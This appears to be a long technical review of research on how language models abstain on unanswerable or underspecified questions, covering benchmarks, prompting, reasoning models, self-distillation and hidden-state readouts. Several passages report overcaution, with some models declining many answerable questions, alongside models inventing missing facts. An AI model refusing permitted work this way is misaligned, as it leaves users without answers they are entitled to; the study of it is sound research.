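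- **Subjective:** the question asks whether *Grey Harbour* is her best book.
- **Underspecified context:** passage B is missing.
- **Underspecified intent:** the question is "Where was she born?", with no sign of who "she" is.

The fifth group includes SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue, QASPER, and the mathematics and science problems that Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

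Kirichenko and colleagues put their instruction in a system prompt, a standing text that precedes the user's question. They told the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, to challenge incorrect assumptions and to ask for clarification of unclear questions. This raised abstention recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision. However, the prompt described most of the benchmark's categories, so the models had been told what to look for. A developer who cannot predict how questions will go wrong may see a smaller benefit. The researchers also doubt that a prompt can make up for poor reasoning about uncertainty.

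Using a larger model did not help much either. Average abstention recall was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 for the version with 405 billion.

### Models that reason before answering

A model that reasons at length might notice missing information more often. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, both trained by other developers, with the ordinary models they were trained from.

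| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.43 |

Accuracy rose slightly in both cases, while recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points. The paper's main figure, a 24% drop, matches the average of the two. Giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes worsened it.

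The test procedure may have contributed to the drop. The researchers stopped the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and added words that introduce a final answer, which could discourage a model from abstaining. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model they could access only through OpenAI's service, had a recall of 0.66, similar to most ordinary models. Changing o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect.

A model's reasoning often contains doubts that are missing from its final answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in five open reasoning models, using mathematics problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact. Their prompt forbade extra assumptions and told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Even so, the models abstained on only 17–54% of the unsolvable problems in the main test.

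In some failures, the model invented the missing fact. In others, it kept returning to the same difficulty until it ran out of tokens. When the researchers interrupted the second kind of failure and asked for an immediate answer, they could get a correct abstention on more than half of the problems. A model interrupted many times might say "I don't know" by chance, so they also asked it to explain what was wrong with the problem, and it often could. Many failures therefore happened after the model had found the flaw, when it had to decide what to do about it.

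This may not hold when models are given retrieved passages. *DeclineCraft* tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, including 300 about features that appeared after the searchable documents were collected. For example, one question is about how much protection copper horse armour gives, but the documents mention only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Without retrieved passages, switching on reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, but with passages the effect varied by model.

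Many of the lost abstentions became claims that the item did not exist. *DeclineCraft* counts these as errors, because old documents cannot show that nobody has added the item since. Counting them as abstentions instead changes the finding about reasoning. AbstentionBench's judge accepts replies that challenge a question's premise, so the two benchmarks can score the same reply differently.

Retrieval itself had a larger effect. One search raised average correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%, although the passages did not contain the answers. Letting the model search up to twice more lowered the rate to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy on answerable questions. More text gives a model more material for a plausible guess. In one case, a model correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered with facts about the Magma Cube.

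*DeclineCraft* also tried a stricter prompt, taken from Muhamed and colleagues, that told models to answer only from the context. With this prompt, the models declined many answerable questions.

### Results for models from 2026

Recent models can be very good at abstaining, but some abstain too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models that use software tools to answer questions about satellite images. Twelve questions have insufficient evidence, and each model attempted them three times, for 36 runs per model. The last column covers answerable questions that require the model to recognise something in an image.

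| Model | Abstentions, insufficient evidence (of 36) | Abstentions, recognition questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have almost identical values in the first column, but Astra declined nine times as many recognition questions. It usually stopped after two tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. Astra declined 25 of the questions in all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time.

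*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) shows the same problem in multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct option was present, the eight models abstained on 0% to 63% of the questions. Removing it raised those rates by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. ChatGPT Astra had the largest increase, from 63.0% to 74.1%, so most of its abstentions had little to do with whether a correct option was available. Some may still have been reasonable, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge cannot detect that the correct option is missing.

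In *AgentAbstain* (2026), 17 models carried out tasks with software tools. They succeeded in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted, but in only 59.1% of those where they should have abstained. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at abstaining than at acting. *DeclineCraft* found no significant link between how well models abstained and their release date or size. *Abstain-R1* (2026) likewise found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

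None of these 2026 benchmarks removes a supporting passage from a short context, so they provide little evidence of how well an instruction would work in that case. They do show how much false abstention differs between models that decline unanswerable questions equally well.

### Rating the context separately

A model told that it may abstain has to judge its evidence and answer the question in one response. Joren and colleagues use a separate language model, the rater, to judge the evidence. The rater is given the question and the context but no answer, and it checks whether the context is sufficient, meaning that some plausible answer follows from it.

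As prompted, the rater lists the smaller questions it would need to settle, including any hidden assumptions and calculations, answers them one at a time, and gives a final rating of 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. For the *Grey Harbour* question, it would have to establish who wrote the book and where that person was born.

With such a rater, a researcher can sort whatever passages a search returns into sufficient and insufficient contexts. Nobody has to write unanswerable questions, delete passages or mark the supporting ones, but people still have to check the rater. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 93% accurate on the hand-labelled examples, and this fell to 87.0% without the worked example in its prompt. The entailment model TRUE reached 82.6% and searching for the answer string reached 80.9%, and both need the reference answer. With only 115 examples, the rater's true accuracy could easily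 be five points higher or lower.

The rater classified 55.4% of the MuSiQue contexts as insufficient, although Joren and colleagues used only the answerable questions, whose contexts should include all the supporting passages. MuSiQue's labels contain some errors, but probably not enough to explain this result. The rater may be too strict about answers that combine several facts. The hand-labelled examples included some questions of this kind, but they came from other datasets.

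If so, models did have enough evidence for some of the correct answers they seemed to give without it. The next table compares results for contexts that people labelled insufficient with results for those that the rater labelled insufficient.

| Model | People's labels: correct (%) | People's labels: abstained (%) | People's labels: wrong (%) | Rater's labels, HotpotQA: correct (%) | Rater's labels, MuSiQue: correct (%) |
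|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 38.3 | 40.4 |

The models were right far less often when people had judged the context insufficient. The questions also differ in difficulty, and only 52 of them were labelled by hand, so the gap does not measure the rater's errors. Joren and colleagues attribute most of the correct answers to memory. They also found lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions and cases where a model supplied one missing fact itself.

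In the hand-labelled group, all three models abstained on at least half of the insufficient contexts but still gave wrong answers on 15–40% of them. When the context was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong on 14.3% of the questions and abstained on 1.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong on 3.2% and abstained on 11.1%.

### Combining the rating with confidence

A developer who wants to enforce the strict rule could make the system abstain whenever the rater finds the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues decided against this because it would discard many correct answers. They instead use the rating as one of two clues to whether the answer is wrong. The other clue is the model's confidence. A logistic regression combines them:

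probability of error = *σ*(*a* − *b* × confidence − *d* × rating),

where *σ* is the same function as in the preference loss, and the program learns *a*, *b* and *d* from answers already marked right or wrong. Suppose that they are 2, 3 and 1, and that a model is 70% confident. The estimated probability of error is 0.25 if the context is sufficient and 0.48 if it is not. A system that abstains above 0.4 would answer in the first case and decline in the second. Moving this threshold changes the coverage.

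For open models, the researchers measured confidence by sampling 20 answers and asking the model repeatedly whether they were correct. For commercial models, they asked for a probability along with the answer.

Adding the rating helped most on HotpotQA. When the system answered few questions, the rating raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 27B's answers by more than 10 points. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5 points at about 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, the regression gave the rating no weight for Gemma, so the combined method was identical to using confidence alone.

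A more accurate rater might have helped more. To save computing time, Joren and colleagues used a smaller rater here, FLAMe, which was right on 87.8% of the hand-labelled examples. It read the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and rated the whole context sufficient if any chunk was. If passages A and B fell into different chunks, neither chunk would be sufficient alone, and FLAMe would wrongly rate the context insufficient.

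The regression needs reference answers to learn which responses were wrong, but it does not need unanswerable questions. Because it works outside the model, it cannot damage the model's ability to answer. In the same study, the share of MuSiQue questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly fell from 28.8% to 23.0% after fine-tuning in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. Its abstentions also fell, from 11.8% of the questions to about 2%.

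### Training a model to act as if instructed

An instruction works only while it is in the prompt. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) trains a model to behave as if it had the instruction even when it doesn't. It uses distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Here the teacher is a frozen copy of the student. Both receive the problem, but only the teacher receives a two-sentence instruction to answer if the given information is enough and abstain otherwise.

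Each update has three steps:

1. The student writes a set of responses to the problem.
2. At every token of a response, both models assign probabilities to the possible next tokens, given the student's text so far.
3. The training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Let *p*ₜ(*v*) be the probability that the student gives to token *v* at position *t*, and *q*ₜ(*v*) the teacher's probability for the same token. The loss for a response of *T* tokens is

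*L* = (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) ln(*p*ₜ(*v*)/*q*ₜ(*v*)).

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is called "reverse" because the student's probabilities provide the weights, so the loss is highest where a continuation has a high probability under the student but a low one under the teacher. Dividing by *T* stops long responses from dominating training.

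Suppose the student has just noticed that a fact is missing. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to inventing the fact and 0.2 to abstaining, while the teacher assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln 0.25, or 0.83. If training moves the student to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence falls to 0.03. The calculation uses neither a reference answer nor a label for whether the problem is answerable.

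Li and Gu's main experiment uses a single problem about a payphone. The price drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes, and the question is how much a 36-minute call costs. The problem does not give the price for the first 16 minutes. The student received ten updates, each based on 32 of its own responses.

The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions. A language model graded the responses.

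| Method | Correct abstention, unanswerable (%) | Correct answers, answerable (%) | False abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0 | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.8 | 90.3 | 0.6 |
| Training on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7 | 90.0 | 0.9 |
| Training on 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4 | 89.1 | 1.2 |
| Training on the payphone problem | 86.1 | 87.1 | 3.2 |

After training on the payphone problem, the model correctly abstained about 158 more times than the original model and gave about 12 fewer correct answers. The 11 false abstentions could account for nearly all of the lost correct answers.

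The student abstained more than the teacher it was trained to imitate. A perfect copy would have matched the instructed model's scores of 74.8% and 90.3%. Ten updates on one problem apparently pushed the student past the teacher, raising both correct and false abstention. Li and Gu report that further updates gradually increase false abstention on hard science questions, so the choice of ten updates matters.

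The results for Qwen3-8B were similar. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, the instruction worked better than the training, with correct abstention of 69.6% compared with 64.1%.

Training mostly changed what the model did after identifying that information was missing. The original Qwen3-4B identified the gap in its reasoning on 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of those. After training, it identified the gap on 356 questions and gave an unsupported answer to 16 of them.

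### Why the payphone problem works

To test whether the missing price mattered, Li and Gu trained the model on the same problem with the price restored. At $0.25 a minute for the first 16 minutes, the call costs $8. Training on this answerable version did not improve correct abstention, which was 47.0% before training and 45.8% after. Training on an algebra problem with no missing facts raised it only to 50.0%.

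A third answerable problem, about picking apples, raised it to 60.9%. Li and Gu group this result with the failures, but the gain is more than a third of that from the payphone problem. Missing information therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the effect.

The subject of the problem mattered less. Five short problems without mathematics, such as one asking which option somebody chose under an unstated rule, raised correct abstention to an average of 76.7%, with a false-abstention rate of 5.4%.

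Li and Gu also propose a way to choose the training example. They sample four responses to each candidate problem and calculate the loss before any training. A high loss means that the instruction changes the model's behaviour on that problem, so the student has something to learn. They ranked 599 problems and trained a separate model on each of six of them.

| Training problems | Average initial loss | Correct abstention (%) |
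|---|---|---|
| Two highest | 0.325 | 80.8 |
| Two in the middle | 0.091 | 82.3 |
| Two lowest | 0.020 | 48.3 |
| Payphone problem (rank 541) | 0.043 | 86.1 |

The score identified two useless examples, but it did not find the best one. The payphone problem ranked in the bottom tenth but beat all six.

The two lowest-ranked problems probably failed because they are answerable, despite being labeled unanswerable. One asks for the largest angle of a triangle whose angles are in the ratio 1:2:3. The angles add up to 180°, so the answer is 90°. The other asks for the smallest number of coins that, added to 53, gives a total above 200 that divides evenly into eight bags. The smallest such total is 208, so the answer is 155. The score may therefore help find false labels among problems constructed to be unanswerable.

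Even with the ranking, the researchers still needed to know which problems were unanswerable. All 599 candidates and the payphone problem came from a set already labelled as missing a premise. The researchers relied on that label to choose the training problems, although the loss never uses it. To show that the method works without the label, they would have to use the score to select problems from a mixture of answerable and unanswerable ones.

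The test questions also resemble the training problem. Nearly all of the unanswerable ones are mathematics problems missing a necessary fact, or exam questions missing the text that introduced them. One physics question asks for "its oscillation frequency" without identifying the object. A model can often detect such a gap from the question alone. But with passages A and C the question is complete, so the model would have to compare it with a text that looks relevant and find that Ida Venn's birthplace is missing.

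Li and Gu did not test retrieved passages, so it is unknown whether the payphone problem would teach a model to abstain when answering from them. The method also requires a teacher that responds to the instruction, because the student has no abstention to imitate when the teacher answers anyway.

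## Can confidence or hidden states reveal that the answer is missing?

A developer can have a system abstain without using instructions or training to change how the model responds. The system calculates a score for each question and abstains when the score suggests that the answer is missing. The score may come from the probabilities of the tokens the model writes or from its hidden states.

### Confidence and semantic entropy

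The simplest score is output confidence, the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. Another is the entropy of the first token, −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the vocabulary. This entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

Both scores depend on wording. If a model splits its probability between "Oslo" and "In Oslo," the first-token entropy is high even though both answers name the same city. Semantic entropy corrects for this by sampling several answers, using an entailment model to group those with the same meaning, and calculating the entropy of the groups. Suppose ten samples for passages A and C consist of "Oslo" five times, "In Oslo" three times and "Bergen" twice. The entropy is 1.03 when the three strings are counted separately, but falls to 0.50 when the two Oslo answers are grouped, which gives shares of 0.8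 and 0.2.

Semantic entropy measures whether the answers agree, not whether the passages support them. If all ten samples were "Oslo," the entropy would be 0, the most confident score possible, even though the passages do not give Venn's birthplace.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The test used SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ, a dataset that includes questions nobody can answer. Half the questions in each dataset were unanswerable. Semantic entropy's AUROC for detecting them averaged 0.53, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was 62% on SQuAD 2.0 and 50% on MuSiQue.

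One possible reason is that these models often abstained. Ten identical abstentions agree perfectly, so they get the same semantic entropy as ten identical wrong answers. A different output score did much better in the same tests, with an average AUROC of 0.78. It compares how likely the model is to start an answer with how likely it is to start an abstention.

### What confidence does predict

Output confidence is more useful for predicting whether an answer is right. Wagner tested five models on SelfAware, with up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions per model. For each question, Wagner recorded the answer's average log-probability, the first-token entropy, and the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Wagner then used logistic regression, trained on labelled questions, to make predictions from either the two output scores or the hidden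 state.

Separate readouts predicted whether a question was answerable and, for answerable questions, whether the model's answer was right. The table gives their AUROC.

| Model | Confidence: right answer | Confidence: answerable question | Hidden state: right answer | Hidden state: answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
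| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Confidence hardly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The average scores for Gemma, on a standardised scale, help to explain why.

| Group | Confidence | Answerability score from the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 0.77 | 0.90 |
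| Answerable, wrong answer | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Gemma was about as confident when it answered an unanswerable question as when it got an answerable one wrong. It got only 28% of the answerable questions right, so most of them had confidence scores like those of the unanswerable questions. Confidence might separate answerable from unanswerable questions better on a dataset where the model gets most of the answerable ones right.

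The hidden-state readout grouped right and wrong answers together, but this could have been because both were labeled "answerable" in training. Wagner ruled this out by retraining the readout without the wrongly answered questions. The new readout still ranked those questions above the unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.97–0.98.

### How much the wording reveals

The near-perfect hidden-state scores are less impressive than they look because SelfAware's unanswerable questions come from different sources than its answerable ones and use different vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words of the question, without a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.87. Asking the model whether it could answer correctly also worked for Gemma (0.88) and Llama (0.81), but much less well for the Qwen models (0.61–0.66).

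Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a dataset of questions from a Reddit forum, using 500 questions with a false premise and 500 without. Both kinds came from the same source, and the word-based classifier reached only 0.59.

| Signal | AUROC on CREPE, five models |
|---|---|
| Output confidence, trained readout | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model to check the premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| Hidden state, trained readouts | 0.69–0.78 |

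The hidden states still contained information that the output scores lacked, but far less than the SelfAware results had suggested. The best results came from the difference of means, which is a simpler readout than logistic regression and which Lavi and colleagues had applied to passages.

Even a readout with an AUROC of about 0.7 can make a prompt more selective. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption, the model challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. Using this prompt only for the 35% of questions with the lowest answerability scores lowered these rates to 42% and 14%. The two groups were equal in size, so the share of justified challenges rose from 56% to 75%.

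Neither SelfAware nor CREPE supplies passages, so these results cannot show whether a hidden state reveals that passage B is missing.

### Separate limits for the two kinds of error

Because confidence and answerability predict different errors, Wagner sets a limit on each type of error. The system may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions, and may return at most half of the model's wrong answers to answerable ones. It answers only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

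A low error rate in a small sample could be luck, so the system passes only if a statistical upper bound on each true error rate is within its limit. With Qwen2.5 3B, the system answered one of 28 unanswerable questions, a rate of 3.6%. The upper bound was 16%, just over the limit, so the system failed.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the system met both limits and kept 12 of the model's 16 correct answers in the test. A threshold on confidence alone kept 5. A learned combination of the two scores kept 13, so it may be the better choice for a developer who only wants to answer as many questions as possible, though two thresholds make it easier to adjust each error rate separately.

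Sixteen correct answers are too few for a precise comparison. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data, the system met both limits 68 times with Llama and only 18 times with Gemma. The limit on wrong answers was also generous, and the system did not meet a stricter one with any of the models.

### From a classifier to a direction

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of missing answers in models that read passages in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. For Natural Questions, they paired each unanswerable question with the most similar paragraph from the same article that annotators had not marked as containing the answer.

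A hint in the prompt that the question might be unanswerable raised Flan-UL2's F1 for detecting unanswerable questions from 46.3 to 92.3 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 6.8 to 67.3 on MuSiQue. Across the models, F1 on answerable questions fell by an average of 8.3%. Even without the hint, the model's lower-ranked candidate responses often included an abstention.

These results suggested that the models had information about answerability that their final answers did not reflect. To look for it, Slobodkin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state for the first generated token, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples. They report that a linear boundary separated the two groups and that a classifier trained on one dataset could also classify questions from the others.

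Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, replaced the classifier with a single direction, the difference between two means:

*v* = (mean hidden state of unanswerable examples) − (mean hidden state of answerable examples).

To score a new question with hidden state *h*, they measure how far *h* extends along this direction:

score = (*h* · *v*)/‖*v*‖.

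A score above a chosen threshold means "unanswerable." Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two can show the calculation.

| Example | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Answerable | (3, 2) | 3.4 |
| Unanswerable | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Unanswerable | (6, 7) | 9.2 |

The means are (5, 6) for the unanswerable examples and (2, 2) for the answerable ones, so *v* is (3, 4), which has length 5. The score of a hidden state (*x*, *y*) is therefore 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*, and a threshold of 5 separates the groups.

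Now suppose another dataset has longer passages, which add 5 to the first number of every hidden state. All four scores rise by 3 and stay in the same order, but the answerable examples now score 5.2 and 6.4, so the old threshold misclassifies both. Raising the threshold to 8 corrects this without changing the direction.

### What the direction does

Each layer of a model gives a different direction. To choose one, Lavi and colleagues added each direction to the model's hidden states and picked the one that most increased the probability of a response starting with "unanswerable." They did this for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on the three datasets that Slobodkin and colleagues used, plus RepLiQA.

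When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, a logistic regression classifier detected about 87% of the unanswerable questions, slightly more than the direction's 83%. On new datasets, the classifier's detection rate fell by an average of 30.2% and the direction's by only 7.4%. However, the classifier transferred better to MuSiQue, as measured by F1. With a threshold tuned on labelled examples from the new dataset, the direction performed within 2.6% of one calculated from that dataset.

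Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of the direction's remaining errors on SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions and judged that the dataset's label was wrong in 26 of them.

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on what the model writes. The researchers tested for an effect by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction while the model was running.

| Change to the hidden state | Abstention, unanswerable (%) | Abstention, answerable (%) |
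|---|---|---|
| Direction added | 96.8 | 95.2 |
| Direction subtracted | 19.4 | 2.0 |

Adding the direction made the models abstain almost every time, even when the passage contained the answer. The direction therefore seems to control how readily the models abstain, which is unsurprising because the researchers selected it for its effect on the word "unanswerable." The experiment does not show that the models use it to compare a question with the evidence.

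### Moving to a new dataset

*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a direction in the hidden states with two ways of training a model to judge its context. The first was LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and keeps the model's original parameters fixed, and the second was a small network that edits the hidden states. Both trained judges responded with 1 if the passage contained enough information and 2 if not.

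The test sets came from SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue, one full and one curated. Each had 1,000 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable questions. The table gives the average share of questions that Qwen2.5 7B judged correctly with each method. The untrained model received the same question about its passage, so it has a single score.

| Method | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
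| Untrained model | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| Direction | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Network that edits hidden states | 0.842 | 0.678 |
| LoRA | 0.912 | 0.689 |

LoRA was the most accurate method on its training dataset, but it did worse than the untrained model on a new dataset, apparently because it had learned features specific to the training dataset. The direction lost only 2.3 points on the new dataset.

The comparison favours the direction in one respect: Luo and colleagues reset its threshold for each new dataset, using the median score of that dataset's unlabelled questions, but did not adjust the trained judges. As in the two-dimensional example, a good ranking can lead to poor decisions when all the scores shift. LoRA's drop of about 22 points might be smaller if its threshold were also reset.

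The method still needs 1,200 labelled examples from the source dataset, half of them unanswerable, to calculate the direction. The median is a suitable threshold only because the researchers made exactly half of the questions in the new dataset unanswerable.

Accuracy differed greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. On the full version of MuSiQue, the direction was right only 70.0% of the time even when it came from the same dataset. Directions from the other datasets scored between 68.7% and 70.4%, so transfer between datasets doesn't explain the low accuracy. LoRA reached 81.6% after training on that dataset, which suggests that a single direction misses some of the available information.

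The paper's full system, YOPO, handles both answering and abstention in a single run of the model. One small network edits the hidden states to improve the answer, but on SQuAD 2.0 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, these edits also lowered the AUROC of the direction's score from 0.836 to 0.782. A second network raised it to 0.811. This network learns to reconstruct the unedited hidden state, so it needs no answerability labels.

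Luo and colleagues tested the system on every combination of three model sizes, three editing methods and four datasets. It gave more correct answers and abstentions in total than the unmodified model in 31 of the 36 combinations. All five exceptions were on the full version of MuSiQue, where learning to answer better had stopped the model from abstaining on its own. The direction and the threshold both came from labelled examples in the dataset being tested.

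### Training with blank passages

If a readout could learn from blank contexts, a developer would not need to find passages that are related to the question but lack the answer. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of logistic regression readouts that differed only in their unanswerable training examples. One readout learned from unanswerable questions with their original passages, and the other from the same questions with the passages deleted. In the *Grey Harbour* example, the unanswerable question would come with passage C for the first readout and no passage for the second.

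The study used questions and labels from SQuAD 2.0 and RepLiQA, so it depends on annotated unanswerable examples. It measures what the passages contribute when those labels are available.

The researchers used the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B at the last token of the prompt. A readout trained on blank passages might rank questions well but produce scores on the wrong scale, so they calibrated both readouts on the same labelled examples with original passages. Calibration fits a rising curve that converts each score into a probability. It can correct a badly placed threshold but doesn't change the order of the scores.

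They then tested the readouts on new questions with their original passages. The SQuAD 2.0 test had 1,312 questions, half of them unanswerable, from 164 articles. The RepLiQA test had 1,280 questions, 260 of them unanswerable, on 256 documents.

| Dataset and model | Brier loss: original passages | Brier loss: blank passages | AUROC: original passages | AUROC: blank passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
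| SQuAD 2.0, Qwen | 0.088 | 0.106 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Gemma | 0.099 | 0.121 | 0.934 | 0.904 |
| RepLiQA, Qwen | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.992 | 0.978 |

Training with the original passages gave better results in all four comparisons. The readouts differed in AUROC, so they ranked the questions differently, and adjusting the threshold could not fix that. Blank passages still produced a useful readout, with an AUROC above 0.9 every time.

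A developer who tested only on blank passages could badly overestimate how well such a readout works. In a preliminary check on the SQuAD 2.0 training articles, readouts trained on blank passages detected other blank passages with an AUROC of 0.998–1.000. With the original passages, their AUROC ranged from 0.534 to 0.924, depending on the model and layer.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the probability of the reply "UNANSWERABLE," which they had prompted the models to give when the passage lacked the answer. On SQuAD 2.0 with Qwen, this probability alone had a Brier loss of 0.097. Adding the blank-passage readout lowered the loss only to 0.095, while adding the original-passage readout lowered it to 0.085.

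Deleting a passage both shortens the prompt and removes content, so either change could have caused the difference. In a smaller experiment, the researchers extended short scenarios with either a sentence that answered the question or an irrelevant sentence of the same length. A readout trained to distinguish the two was right 97% of the time for Qwen, averaged over the two classes. A readout whose negative training examples had no added sentence reached 90%. For Gemma, the figures were 94% and 92%, a difference that could be due to chance.

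### More correct answers, more unsupported ones

Zhang and colleagues then used the readouts to veto answers. Each model responded once to each of the 11,873 questions in the SQuAD 2.0 development set, and the system either kept the response or replaced it with an abstention. They set each readout's threshold to the value that gave the best F1 on 128 other answers.

| Veto | Qwen: F1 | Qwen: correct answers rejected | Qwen: unsupported answers rejected | Gemma: F1 | Gemma: correct answers rejected | Gemma: unsupported answers rejected |
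|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.51 | 0 | 0 | 70.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on blank passages | 78.71 | 1,060 | 864 | 76.92 | 587 | 1,450 |
| Trained on original passages | 82.70 | 558 | 762 | 78.85 | 157 | 1,159 |

Using the original passages instead of blank ones raised F1 by 3.99 points for Qwen and 1.93 for Gemma. The veto kept 502 more correct answers for Qwen and 430 more for Gemma, but it also let through more answers to unanswerable questions, 102 for Qwen and 291 for Gemma.

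SQuAD 2.0's F1 gives the same weight to losing a correct answer as to allowing an unsupported one. At these thresholds, the blank-passage veto would be better for Gemma if an unsupported answer were more than about 1.5 times as harmful as a lost correct answer, and for Qwen if it were more than about 5 times as harmful.

The veto was not clearly worthwhile for Qwen, which already abstained fairly well. Its gain of 1.19 points over no veto could be due to chance, and the blank-passage veto made results worse. For Gemma, either veto was much better than none, but the original-passage veto beat one based on the probability of "UNANSWERABLE" by only 0.72 points, which could also be due to chance.

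### Where blank passages did better

The advantage of original passages over blank ones depended on the type of readout. Zhang and colleagues compared the two across 16 combinations of dataset, model, layer and readout, each with the output score included. Blank passages gave a lower Brier loss in six combinations, by at most 0.004. The largest advantage for original passages was 0.022.

Five of those six cases used the difference of means, the method used by Lavi and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues. With that method, blank passages did better in five of eight comparisons. A developer using a direction might therefore lose little by calculating it from blank passages. They would still need another way to set the threshold, because this study calibrated every readout on labelled examples with passages.

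RepLiQA was a poor test of whether a readout relates the question to the passage. A classifier that used only the question reached an AUROC of 0.982. Another, which used only the word counts of the question and passage, reached a balanced accuracy of 95.3%, higher than the original-passage readouts for Qwen (91.6%) and Gemma (86.8%).

On RepLiQA, training on examples with their original passages also reduced the word-count classifier's Brier loss, from 0.099 to 0.041, so the benefit is not specific to hidden states. Similar classifiers were right only 51–54% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, which makes the SQuAD 2.0 results better evidence that hidden states contain information about the passage.

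### Why a model might answer anyway

If hidden states indicate that an answer is missing, it is puzzling that models so often give one. Nguyen and colleagues try to identify the parts of a model that are responsible. They start with the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, and define a margin:

Δ = (highest logit of a token that starts an answer) − (highest logit of a token that starts an abstention).

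The list of abstention tokens has 17 entries, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unanswerable," and every other token counts as the start of an answer. A positive Δ means the model favors answering over abstaining. The sign of Δ matched the model's full response in 97.6% of cases.

The margin is roughly the sum of contributions from the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and its MLP sublayers, which process each position separately. The researchers gave each component they tested a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (on) that multiplies its output. They trained the gates on labelled questions to raise Δ for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open or close all the gates.

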